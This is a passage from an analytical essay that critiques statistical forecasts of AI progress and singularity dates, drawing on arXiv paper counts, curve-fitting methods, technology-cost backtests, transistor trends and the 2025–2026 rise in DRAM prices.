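arXiv changed its rules for the same reason. From 31 October 2025, Singh (2025) reports, its computer-science section has required proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view). Ordinary research papers are exempt, according to The Decoder, which adds that arXiv had never officially accepted the other two kinds and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. In May 2026, Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI text.

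The October rule had at most a modest effect on the total. New computer-science articles fell 17 percent, from 13,732 in October 2025 to 11,386 in November, but November had three fewer weekdays, and the number per weekday fell by only 5 percent. In 2019, the number per weekday rose by 5 percent between the same two months. The rule may therefore have removed about a tenth of the articles, but a single earlier year is a weak basis for that estimate. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to cumulative arXiv counts up to 2023. Anyone who fits a curve through the months around the rule would have to separate a change in policy from a change in research.

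Companies have become less visible in the published record. In the Stanford HAI data, industry papers among each year's 100 most cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Yet companies produced 91.6 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without training code. Citation lists for recent years can still shift, so the 2024 figure may change, but only a large revision would reverse the trend. Developers of the most capable systems also have a commercial reason to publish less.

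The number of AI papers now depends partly on AI progress, which it is supposed to predict. Better AI helps each researcher write more papers and attracts more people to the field. It also gives companies more reason to keep their methods secret and moderators more reason to reject submissions. Any of these effects could produce a correlation between paper counts and AI capability, even if additional papers did nothing to improve AI.

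If language models inflate paper counts, an idea-production equation that uses papers as its input will overstate the effort behind a given amount of progress. Research productivity will then look too low, and ideas will look harder to find than they are. Unpublished company research has the opposite effect because the counts omit it. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

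An equation that predicts the calendar year has no such offset, because each additional paper makes its estimate later. In the 2021 study's first equation, a third more papers on AI and machine learning would make the estimate about a year later, even if nobody had done any more research.

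## Fitting curves with an end date or a ceiling

Priyadarshini and colleagues had to take their singularity dates from Vinge and Kurzweil because a regression on the calendar year does not single out any year. A hyperbola, by contrast, becomes infinite on a definite date, and a logistic curve has a date when growth is fastest and begins to slow. Fitting either curve to a series produces such a date, however weak the evidence for it.

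### Three formulas for the same data

An exponential curve grows by a constant percentage, so it becomes very large but never infinite. A hyperbola has the form

x = k/(t_s − t) + c

where t_s is the date at which x becomes infinite, and k and c set the scale and the starting level. If c is zero, x doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 32 years left, the next doubling takes 16 years, the one after it 8 years, and the one after that 4. A logistic curve has the form

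x = A/(1 + e^(−(t − M)/W))

A logistic curve grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at the midpoint M, when it has reached half of its ceiling A, and then levels off. The width W determines how long this takes.

Suppose a series has the value 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5 and 38 in year 10. An exponential with an added constant, a hyperbola and a logistic curve each have three adjustable numbers, so each can pass exactly through these points:

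| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 15 | 70 | 80 | 66 |
| 20 | 129 | 290 | 102 |
| 25 | 234 | No value | 138 |
| 50 | 4,461 | No value | 198 |

The hyperbola becomes infinite in the middle of year 22, and the logistic curve levels off at 200. R-squared is 1 for all three curves, so the data are no basis for choosing among them.

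A theory of growth might. Several of the models that Sandberg reviews come down to

rate of increase of X = g × X^φ

where X is the level of technology or knowledge. If φ (phi) is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite in a finite time, and the simple hyperbola is the case where φ is 2. The idea-production equation takes this form when AI does all the research, with φ = 1 + λ − β. The time left until X becomes infinite is

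1/((φ − 1) × present growth rate).

A quantity that now grows by 10 percent a year would reach infinity in 10 years if φ is 2, 100 years if it is 1.1, and 1,000 years if it is 1.01. Fitting a simple hyperbola assumes that φ is 2, and that assumption affects the forecast date more than any other.

General arguments also suggest a ceiling or at least a slowdown. Sandberg points out that nothing can expand faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time. This eventually rules out exponential growth in anything that needs material resources. The amount of knowledge to discover may also be finite. Neither argument implies a date, and both limits could be very far away.

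A growth model that predicts an infinite value could still be accurate until shortly before its end date. Theories of gravity also produce infinities, and Sandberg takes these to mark the point where a theory stops applying. He also warns that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

### A date from papers about "emergence"

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is a deliberately comic blog post, complete with a countdown to the millisecond. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

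| Measure | Could it become infinite? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | No, the maximum is 100% | No date |
| Tokens (fragments of text) per dollar, as a logarithm | Yes | No date |
| Time between releases of leading models, inverted | Depends on the method of inversion | No date |
| Share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot | No, the maximum is 100% | No date, only two data points |
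| arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months | Yes | A Tuesday in 2034 |

For any given t_s, the hyperbola is a straight line in 1/(t_s − t), so ordinary regression finds the best k and c, leaving only t_s to search for. Pedersen reports that searching for a single t_s for all five series does not work. The total error keeps falling as t_s moves later, so the search picks the latest date it allows. This happens because a hyperbola with a distant t_s is almost a straight line in t, which fits most of the series well enough.

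The post therefore tests each series separately by calculating R-squared for a range of candidate dates. If R-squared peaks at a finite date and then declines, the post treats the series as curving toward infinity. If R-squared keeps rising, a straight line fits better. Only the count of papers on emergence has a peak. Pedersen says that lines fit the other four series better, but for every possible date some hyperbola passes exactly through the two Copilot points, so they are not evidence for a line or any other curve.

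This test only compares hyperbolas with straight lines, so any series that curves upward will have a peak, even one that will never become infinite. The three points in the earlier example give a perfect R-squared at year 22.5, but they also lie on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200. An exact exponential with the values 10, 20 and 40 in years 0, 5 and 10 has its peak at year 20, ten years after the last value. Repeating the test every five years with the latest three values would always put the singularity ten years away. In year 15, for example, those values are 20, 40 and 80, and the peak is at year 25.

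The post checks how much each series contributes. Removing the emergence papers moves the date to the edge of the search range, while removing any one of the other series leaves it unchanged. A reader soon pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, reran the fit and got the same date to the millisecond.

The post also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for t_s, but the interval assumes that the hyperbola is correct. Even if it is, the interval is probably too narrow, because each count covers the previous twelve months. Counts taken less than a year apart include some of the same papers, so their errors are not independent.

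Pedersen admits that the series measures human attention rather than what machines can do, and that it is unclear whether excitement among researchers comes before or after progress. The word "emergent" may also have come into fashion, as "LLM" did in titles. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people react at an accelerating one. But at least one of the "linear" measures is growing exponentially, because the straight line was fitted to the logarithm of tokens per dollar. Pedersen then reinterprets the 2034 date as the point when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about AI, which a count of papers cannot show.

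### Waves with a ceiling

Jin and colleagues chose a formula that levels off and reached the opposite conclusion, that the singularity will not come soon. They describe AI as a series of waves, each with its own logistic curve, and add the curves together:

total = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ its midpoint and wᵢ its width. Jin and colleagues fitted this formula to 60 data points from Our World in Data, which give the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. With three waves, the formula has ten parameters. The third wave, deep learning, has a ceiling of about 1,665 systems and a midpoint in 2024, when new systems should appear fastest. They expect it to fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. They consider a wave finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, when any logistic curve has reached 97 percent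 of its ceiling.

The three-wave formula has an R-squared of 0.9996, compared with 0.9452 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues say this strongly refutes the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. However, they fitted a running total, which makes a high R-squared easy to get, as with Hendry's cumulative rainfall. Suppose that for 60 years the number of new systems per year varied randomly around 10, with a standard deviation of 5 and no growth. Regressing the yearly numbers on the calendar year would give an expected R-squared of about 0.02, while regressing their running total would give about 0.997. Fitting the number of new systems in each year would be a harder test and would show more directly whether growth was slowing.

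A more serious problem is that, in the comparison table by Jin and colleagues, a formula with an end date fits the history of AI systems about as well as their three waves, which have a ceiling. The formula is a log-periodic power law, which combines a power of the time remaining before a critical date with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. Sandberg reports that Johansen and Sornette had used such laws to argue that world population and economic output were heading for an abrupt change of regime. The law has an R-squared of 0.9995. On the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, it scores 168.88 against 168.55 for the three waves, which is practically a tie. The waves do have a smaller average percentage error, 3 percent against 15, but percentage errors give great weight to the small counts of the early decades, which reveal little about whether AI is about to level off.

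The ceiling itself is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between the two. Adding up those curves should give roughly the same result as fitting the total directly. Calculated from their published parameters, with a₀ set to zero, the two compare as follows:

| Cumulative systems | Total fitted directly | Three parts added up |
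|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 244 | 244 |
| 2023 | 771 | 768 |
| 2040 | 1,699 | 1,247 |
| Final ceiling | 1,743 | 1,255 |

The two versions match almost perfectly over the range of the data and then diverge. All three parts have passed their midpoints by late 2022, so growth in their sum is already slowing by then, while the direct fit continues to accelerate until the middle of 2024. By 2040 the two versions differ by about 450 systems, but the formula that Jin and colleagues give for their 95 percent intervals would allow an error of no more than about three. That formula applies to the average height of a straight line and leaves out most of the uncertainty about a curve's ceiling.

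This uncertainty is typical of logistic curves that have not yet passed their midpoint. Well before the midpoint, the curve is nearly exponential, so doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by 0.69 widths (three years for the third wave) leaves the early part almost unchanged. The fitted wave had reached 42 percent of its ceiling in 2023, so the data contain some information about a slowdown, but only from the last few years.

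Even a correct ceiling would apply only to the current wave. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to begin quietly as the third runs out, and their formula can include it as another curve. Kurzweil has long described computing in a similar way. As Sandberg summarises it, each method of making computers faster improves exponentially until it is exhausted, and then a new method takes over, so overall growth continues. Both forecasts are compatible with a sequence of S-shaped curves. They differ on when the next wave will come and how large it will be, and the fitted curves contain no information about either.

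Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a way to guess when a trend will end without fitting a ceiling. Suppose a passer-by knows nothing about a geyser except that it last erupted ten minutes ago. Their median estimate of the time until the next eruption should also be ten minutes, because they have no reason to think they arrived especially early or late in the cycle. Applied to deep learning, with the 2012 image-recognition contest as the starting point, this method gives a median end date of 2040. That is close to the forecast from the logistic waves, but the method also gives a one-in-four chance that the trend ends before 2031 and the same chance that it lasts beyond 2068. It assumes that the observer knows nothing else about AI, which is rarely true.

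### Checking the ceiling against other series

To support their result, Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to three other series: cumulative arXiv papers from 2008 to 2023, transistors per graphics chip, and internet users. They call this cross-validation, but they left no data out. All three series rose over much the same period, so similar midpoints are weak confirmation. The internet data appear to come from the World Bank's figures for the share of people online, which cannot exceed 100 percent and so must level off whatever happens to AI.

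For the arXiv total, the fitted ceiling is 388,933 papers, the midpoint 2024.88 and the width 3.09. The number of new papers in 2025 is the difference between the curve's values for 2025 and 2024:

198,242 − 166,961 = 31,281

The same calculation gives 31,087 for 2026, after which the yearly number should fall.

This prediction cannot be checked against actual submissions because the paper never defines the total it predicts. It names eight subjects, including computer vision, robotics and data structures. Their separate curves add up to about 124,000 papers in 2023, compared with 137,000 on the curve for the total. The total may include other subjects, and the paper does not explain whether an article listed under two subjects counts once or twice. arXiv's count of new articles for 2025 is more than four times the predicted number, but it covers all of computer science.

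Growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. The fitted curve has about 24,000 new papers in 2022, so it implies an increase of about a third by 2025. New computer-science articles on arXiv increased by 95 percent over those three years. The curve was already too low in its second year beyond the data, unless the chosen subjects grew much more slowly than the rest of computer science, which seems unlikely given the interest in AI. Language models may have inflated the number of papers, so research could have slowed even if the curve is too low.

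The separate curve for computation and language, the arXiv section that covers language processing, looks wrong even without a count of actual papers. Its fitted midpoint is early 2022, which would mean that the yearly number of new papers began to fall several months before ChatGPT came out.

### An infinite population in November 2026

The best-known hyperbola with an end date describes world population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and found that the population's doubling time had kept shrinking. Extending that pattern made the population infinite on the date in the title. According to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026), von Foerster did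 not expect this to happen. He meant it as a warning about uncontrolled growth, and the date marked where the equation stopped making physical sense.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, gives a simplified version, in millions of people:

population = 215,000/(2027 − year)

This fits estimates for the years 1000 to 1970 with an R-squared of 0.996. An economic model by Michael Kremer, which Sandberg describes, provides a plausible mechanism. In the model, a larger population produces more inventions, which allow the population to grow further. Growth then depends on the square of population, so φ is 2 and the result is a hyperbola.

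For the beginning of 2026, the simplified equation gives 215 billion people. The actual number is around 8.3 billion, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. The mechanism broke down because people began having fewer children even as technology kept improving. Sandberg dates the departure from the curve to about 1970, while IBTimes UK puts it around 1993. The dates may differ because one is based on growth rates and the other on totals. To stay on a hyperbola, the population must grow each year by 1 divided by the years remaining until the end date, which works out to 1.8 percent in 1970 and 2.9 percent in 1993. Slower growth can take decades to produce a visible gap in the total.

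The slowdown began more than fifty years before the end date, so the date was also wrong as an estimate of when the trend would change. This forecast was made under more favourable conditions than forecasts of AI, because it had a direct measure of the quantity being forecast, data covering many centuries and a theory that predicted the shape of the curve.

### Dates from lists of milestones

Other forecasters have fitted curves to the whole history of life and technology. Theodore Modis compiled 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The gaps between them get steadily shorter. Sandberg reports that Modis fitted a logistic curve to the growth of complexity that these milestones imply and concluded that the present was about halfway up the curve. Kurzweil replotted the same list and concluded that the rate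 of major change was doubling every decade. Modis responded by criticizing Kurzweil's methods.

Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the list. He converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years became 0.01 milestones per year, and obtained

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

with an R-squared of 0.9989. He then did the same with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and got an end date of 2027, a constant of 1.886 and an R-squared of 0.9991. Modis and Panov had worked independently and had no sources in common. Korotayev found only one milestone with nearly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev takes the agreement between the two equations as evidence of a real regularity in evolution and history.

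A simpler explanation is that the pattern comes from how people choose events. Suppose someone picks events so that each is half as long ago as the one before, such as 8 billion years ago, 4 billion, 2 billion and so on. After an event x years ago, the next comes x/2 years later, so the rate is 2/x milestones per year. This is a perfect hyperbola with a constant of 2, close to both of Korotayev's constants, and it becomes infinite at the present. A compiler could easily produce such a list unintentionally, because people know much more about recent times and tend to find recent changes more important. Sandberg raises both concerns and adds that compilers can cherry-pick events, even unconsciously. Two compilers chose mostly different events and still got the same spacing, but this may be due more to how people summarise the past than to what happened in it.

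The gaps also depend on how events are grouped into milestones. Modis counts the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one milestone, dated 50 years before 2000. Counting them as several milestones would make the latest rates much higher.

The high R-squared is also weak evidence for the exact date. The rates range over about eight orders of magnitude, so almost any curve with the right general slope will account for most of their variation. Moving the end date from 2029 to 2000 would change the calculated rate at the invention of agriculture by only 0.3 percent, and the rates at older milestones by even less. The end date depends mainly on the most recent intervals, and only four intervals in Modis's list begin within the last six centuries.

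Gerald Hawkins's "mindstep equation", which Sandberg mentions, is based on even less data. It uses five data points to date fundamental changes in human thinking. The dates depend on the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which can never exceed one third, so the equation gives no dates after 2053.

Korotayev thinks that the date around 2029 is more likely to mark an inflection point, after which development slows, than infinitely fast progress. In Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, an interview about a 2020 study he co-wrote, he says that one singularity occurred in 2018 and that the next will come in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. The study divides history into four production eras, each shorter than the last, and assumes that every era goes through the same six phases in constant proportions. By "singularity" he again means an inflection point, not the event that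 Good and Vinge had in mind.

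## How well hardware trends have continued

Hardware trends, unlike singularity dates, have decades of recorded outcomes, so researchers can run rolling-origin tests, or backtests, on many technologies at once. The results give a realistic idea of how far off extrapolations usually are.

### Backtests on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs against historical data on 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, beer and aluminium. Each technology had 10 to 39 consecutive years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For every possible starting year, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data by ordinary regression, forecast the cost in each later year and recorded the error on a logarithmic scale.

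| Formula | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | Time: the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year |
| Wright's law | Experience: the cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number ever made |
| Wright's law with a lag | The same, using the total from a year earlier |
| Goddard | Scale: the cost depends on the current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Experience and scale |
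| Nordhaus | Experience and time |

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but produced such large and inconsistent forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast, so the error itself grew faster and faster. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected size of the error, so outcomes outside them would not be surprising.

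Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose a product's cost falls 10 percent a year and the total number made doubles every three years. Cost then falls 27 percent with each doubling, and both laws give the same forecast. If production sped up to a doubling every two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 15 percent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to separate the two explanations. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

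### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Their forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change over the past m years for each of the t years ahead. Its error has two parts. The t future shocks add up, and if each has a standard deviation of K, together they contribute K²t to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average over only m past changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies it by t, which adds K²t²/m. In total,

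variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m).

With 23 years of data and a forecast 25 years ahead, this is

K² × (25 + 625/23) = 52.2 K²,

so the typical error is about 7.2 times K. The two parts contribute almost equally here, and for longer forecasts the uncertain drift matters more. By contrast, the textbook interval widens to only about 1.5 times the scatter around the line, because it assumes that each shock disappears the following year.

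Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. To get as many tests as possible, they estimated the drift from only five yearly changes at a time. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each forecast's error by the technology's volatility K so that they could pool the errors.

The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over into the next year, and they got a good match by adding 0.63 times the previous year's shock to each yearly change. However, they chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. Averaging estimates from the individual cost series gave only 0.25, so the higher value may also be compensating for something else, such as gradual changes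 in the drift.

The table applies both versions to the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM and transistors, again forecasting 25 years ahead from 23 years of data.

| | Cost of DRAM | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in log cost per year | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Volatility K | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Typical error, independent shocks | Factor of 16 | Factor of 6 |
| Typical error, shocks that carry over | Factor of 42 | Factor of 11 |
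| The same errors as years of average progress | 6 to 8 years | 3 to 5 years |

A factor of 42 in price is only about eight years of progress at DRAM's average rate. Predictions of when memory will reach a certain price can therefore be fairly accurate, provided that the rate doesn't change much.

This uncertainty is typical of fast-moving technologies. Across the 53 series, volatility (K) was roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. It was 0.02 for milk prices in the United States and 0.83 for the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than anything else in the sample.

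The backtest probably makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster partway through the record could not have done. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. But their forecasts improved as they used more past data, which suggests that rates of progress were fairly stable. They also found that structural breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

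### Errors in both directions

In Farmer and Lafond's backtest, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, although there were few of them. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made in various past years for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Models based on Moore's or Wright's law were closer than experts' estimates, but all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though experts had done worse in the test.

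Progress in information technology also sped up over the long run. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six data series, covering storage, bandwidth, calculation speed and the cost of each. Five of the series began in the nineteenth century. Using only record-setting observations, they found that exponential growth did not fit any of the six because the doubling times had been getting shorter.

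Nagy and colleagues' main alternative was a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, like the hyperbolas fitted to world population. Two exponentials with a break between them fit the data about as well, and so did a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues concluded that they could not rank these formulas from the data and that estimates of the date when the curve becomes infinite were too uncertain to be useful. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so they could learn little from it about the slowdowns that began around that time.

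### Processor speed

A processor's clock rate is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 100 million steps per second in 1994, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz, or GHz) at the end of 2004. Around 2000, Intel expected the Pentium 4 design to eventually reach about 10 GHz. The 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap projected roughly 11.5 GHz for 2010, but Intel's desktop processors still ran below 4 GHz that year.

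Clock rates stopped rising because Dennard scaling ended. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter, as long as they lowered the voltage in proportion. The power that a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

where capacitance measures how much electric charge it takes to switch the transistor at a given voltage. Halving every dimension halves the capacitance. With half the voltage and twice the clock rate, each transistor uses

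1/2 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/4

as much power. Four times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller transistor uses as much power as before:

1/2 × 1 × 2 = 1

A chip with four times as many transistors in the same area produces four times as much heat. Manufacturers kept making transistors smaller but stopped raising the clock rate. In some chips, part of the circuitry now has to stay off at any given time to prevent overheating.

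Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, about 1.6 times the speed of 2004. If speeds had kept growing at their 1994–2004 rate, they would have reached about 5,500 GHz. Farmer and Lafond did not test clock rates, but if these were as volatile as the cost of hard disks (K = 0.32), the forecast error is two to three times the typical error for a 20-year forecast based on ten years of data. Under their formula, an error that large would have a probability of only a few percent. An engineer who knew about the voltage problem could have predicted the slowdown.

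The plateau in clock rates affected programs that have to run one step after another. Manufacturers found another way to make processors faster by adding cores, which are separate processing units on one chip, but only some tasks can use many cores efficiently. Training a neural network is one of them, because it consists largely of multiplications that can run side by side. AI researchers moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic units. AI advanced rapidly during the two decades in which clock rates barely changed, so anyone using clock rates to predict AI progress would have wrongly expected stagnation.

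### Transistors per chip

The transistor count has stayed close to its old trend. *Neuromorphic engineering* compares the 2,300 transistors of an early microprocessor with the 200 billion of a modern GPU, an almost 90-million-fold increase. Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026, has 336 billion. The count therefore doubled every 2.03 years on average between 1971 and 2026, the same rate that Our World in Data calculated for 1971–2021.

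However, manufacturers can also raise the transistor count by making chips larger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) measured transistors per square millimetre in each year's densest chip from Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013.

| | Doubling time, early phase | Doubling time, later phase |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 14 months | 25 months |
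| Transistors per square millimetre | 17 months | 33 months |

The later phase begins in the early 1970s. The two rows differ because the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, doubled in area about every eight years. In the later phase, larger dies accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth in transistor counts.

Transistor density also rose unevenly. Burg and Ausubel identify six waves, in each of which density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Extrapolating from a rapid phase would therefore have predicted far too much growth, and extrapolating from a flat one almost none. The last wave in their fit levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre. They thought another wave was due and suggested that demand from AI might pay for it. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has about 98 million per square millimetre,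 so the level where the sixth wave flattened was not a limit on the technology.

Dies cannot keep growing, because the machines that print circuits can only expose an area of about 850 square millimetres at a time. Chip makers now get around this by joining several dies in one package. ChinaTalk's *RIP Gordon Moore* lists such packaging among the methods that have taken over from simple shrinking. Nvidia's published figures show the effect on the count:

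| GPU | Year | Transistors | Dies | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 1 | 54 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 1 | 80 billion |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2 | 104 billion |

From 2020 to 2024, the number of transistors per GPU doubled about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but the number per die took more than four years to double, with all of the dies close to the maximum size. Growth per die was slow partly because the B200 uses a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process. With only one die instead of two, the B200 would have fallen well below the trend.

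The count therefore depends on what qualifies as a chip. In 2019, Cerebras built a processor from most of a silicon wafer, a disc normally cut into many dies. It had 1.2 trillion transistors, more than three times as many as Rubin, which came seven years later. Burg and Ausubel note that it was 56 times the size of the largest GPU of its time. A series that included it would jump far above Moore's law, even though transistors had not become smaller.

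The data have become less reliable too. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes in 2014, and Burg and Ausubel could not confirm the unofficial estimates that have circulated since.

### Memory prices

After 2010, the long fall in DRAM prices slowed to roughly tenfold every 14 years. Blok also notes a "dramatic slowdown" in *Trends in Computing (2011)*, a personal record of component prices with data to 2021. DRAM prices began to rise sharply in 2025.

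TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay for DRAM. Its figures give the change from the previous quarter:

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | Estimate after the quarter |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | Forecast made during the quarter |
| Q2 2026 | About +80% | Estimate after the quarter |
| Q3 2026 | About +40% | Estimate after the quarter |
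| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | Forecast made during the quarter |

The first two rows come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The rows for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, and the last row comes from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. The first and last rows cover conventional DRAM, which excludes the stacked memory used in AI chips. ITHome does not specify which kinds of DRAM its figures include.

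Together, the first four changes multiply to a sevenfold increase in a year, which probably overstates the rise in the average price buyers paid. The industry's revenue grew by a factor of about 4.7, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to more than $192.6 billion a year later. Unless manufacturers shipped fewer bits, the average price rose less than fivefold. Long-term contracts that limit the price for almost half of all purchases may explain part of the difference.

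Even a fivefold increase would cancel about ten years of progress at the rate since 2010. In the random-walk model, with the volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM, the change is four to six times the typical error of a one-year forecast. The model assumes that shocks follow a bell curve, which would make a change this large almost impossible. Some of the excess may be temporary, since yearly averages would smooth out a short spike, but the model clearly did not allow for a shock of this kind.

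Special forecasters also underestimated the rise in DRAM prices. According to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), TrendForce first expected an increase of 8–13 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025. In October it raised that forecast to 18–23 percent, less than half of the eventual increase. Its forecast for the next quarter rose from 55–60 percent in early January, as reported in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), to 90–95 percent by late February.

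### How AI raised the price of memory

The shortage came largely from demand for AI. Language models need memory for the model itself and for intermediate results, which are stored to avoid reprocessing earlier text. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer and the number of users grows. Cloud companies placed large additional orders for servers, and memory manufacturers moved production toward server memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits next to AI chips. HBM uses the same factory capacity as ordinary DRAM, so less was left for other buyers. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that smartphone production has kept shrinking as memory costs rise, and that supply for personal computers may fall in 2027.

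For most of its history, DRAM became cheaper because manufacturing improved, and cheaper memory made larger programs affordable. In 2025 and 2026, progress in AI raised the price instead. As AI systems became more useful, their operators bought more memory, and factories could not expand quickly enough to meet the demand. The correlation between memory prices and AI capability was therefore negative in the earlier period and positive in the later one.

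A regression fitted to the earlier period cannot detect such a reversal. In the first equation by Priyadarshini and colleagues, a five- to sevenfold rise in the price of memory lowers the estimated year by about 1.5 to 1.9, although one year had passed. If the estimated year measured progress toward a singularity, as they suggest, an AI boom that raised memory prices would count as a loss of progress.

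The high price can also slow AI down. ITHome cites a report that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would then have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50 percent more GPUs. Forecasters who use memory prices therefore need to work out whether a change comes from supply or demand. Data on the number of bits shipped help, because an increase in supply lowers the price and raises shipments, while an increase in demand raises both.

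New factories will probably lower memory prices again eventually. TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 already implies a much slower rise, partly because makers of phones and personal computers can hardly pay more. But this depends on how fast demand for AI grows, so forecasting memory prices now requires forecasting AI as well.

### Performance per dollar of AI chips

For AI, the most relevant price is that of the specialised chips that run the models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimates that these chips' performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. That is slower than the 16-month doubling time Kurzweil gave for computing in general.

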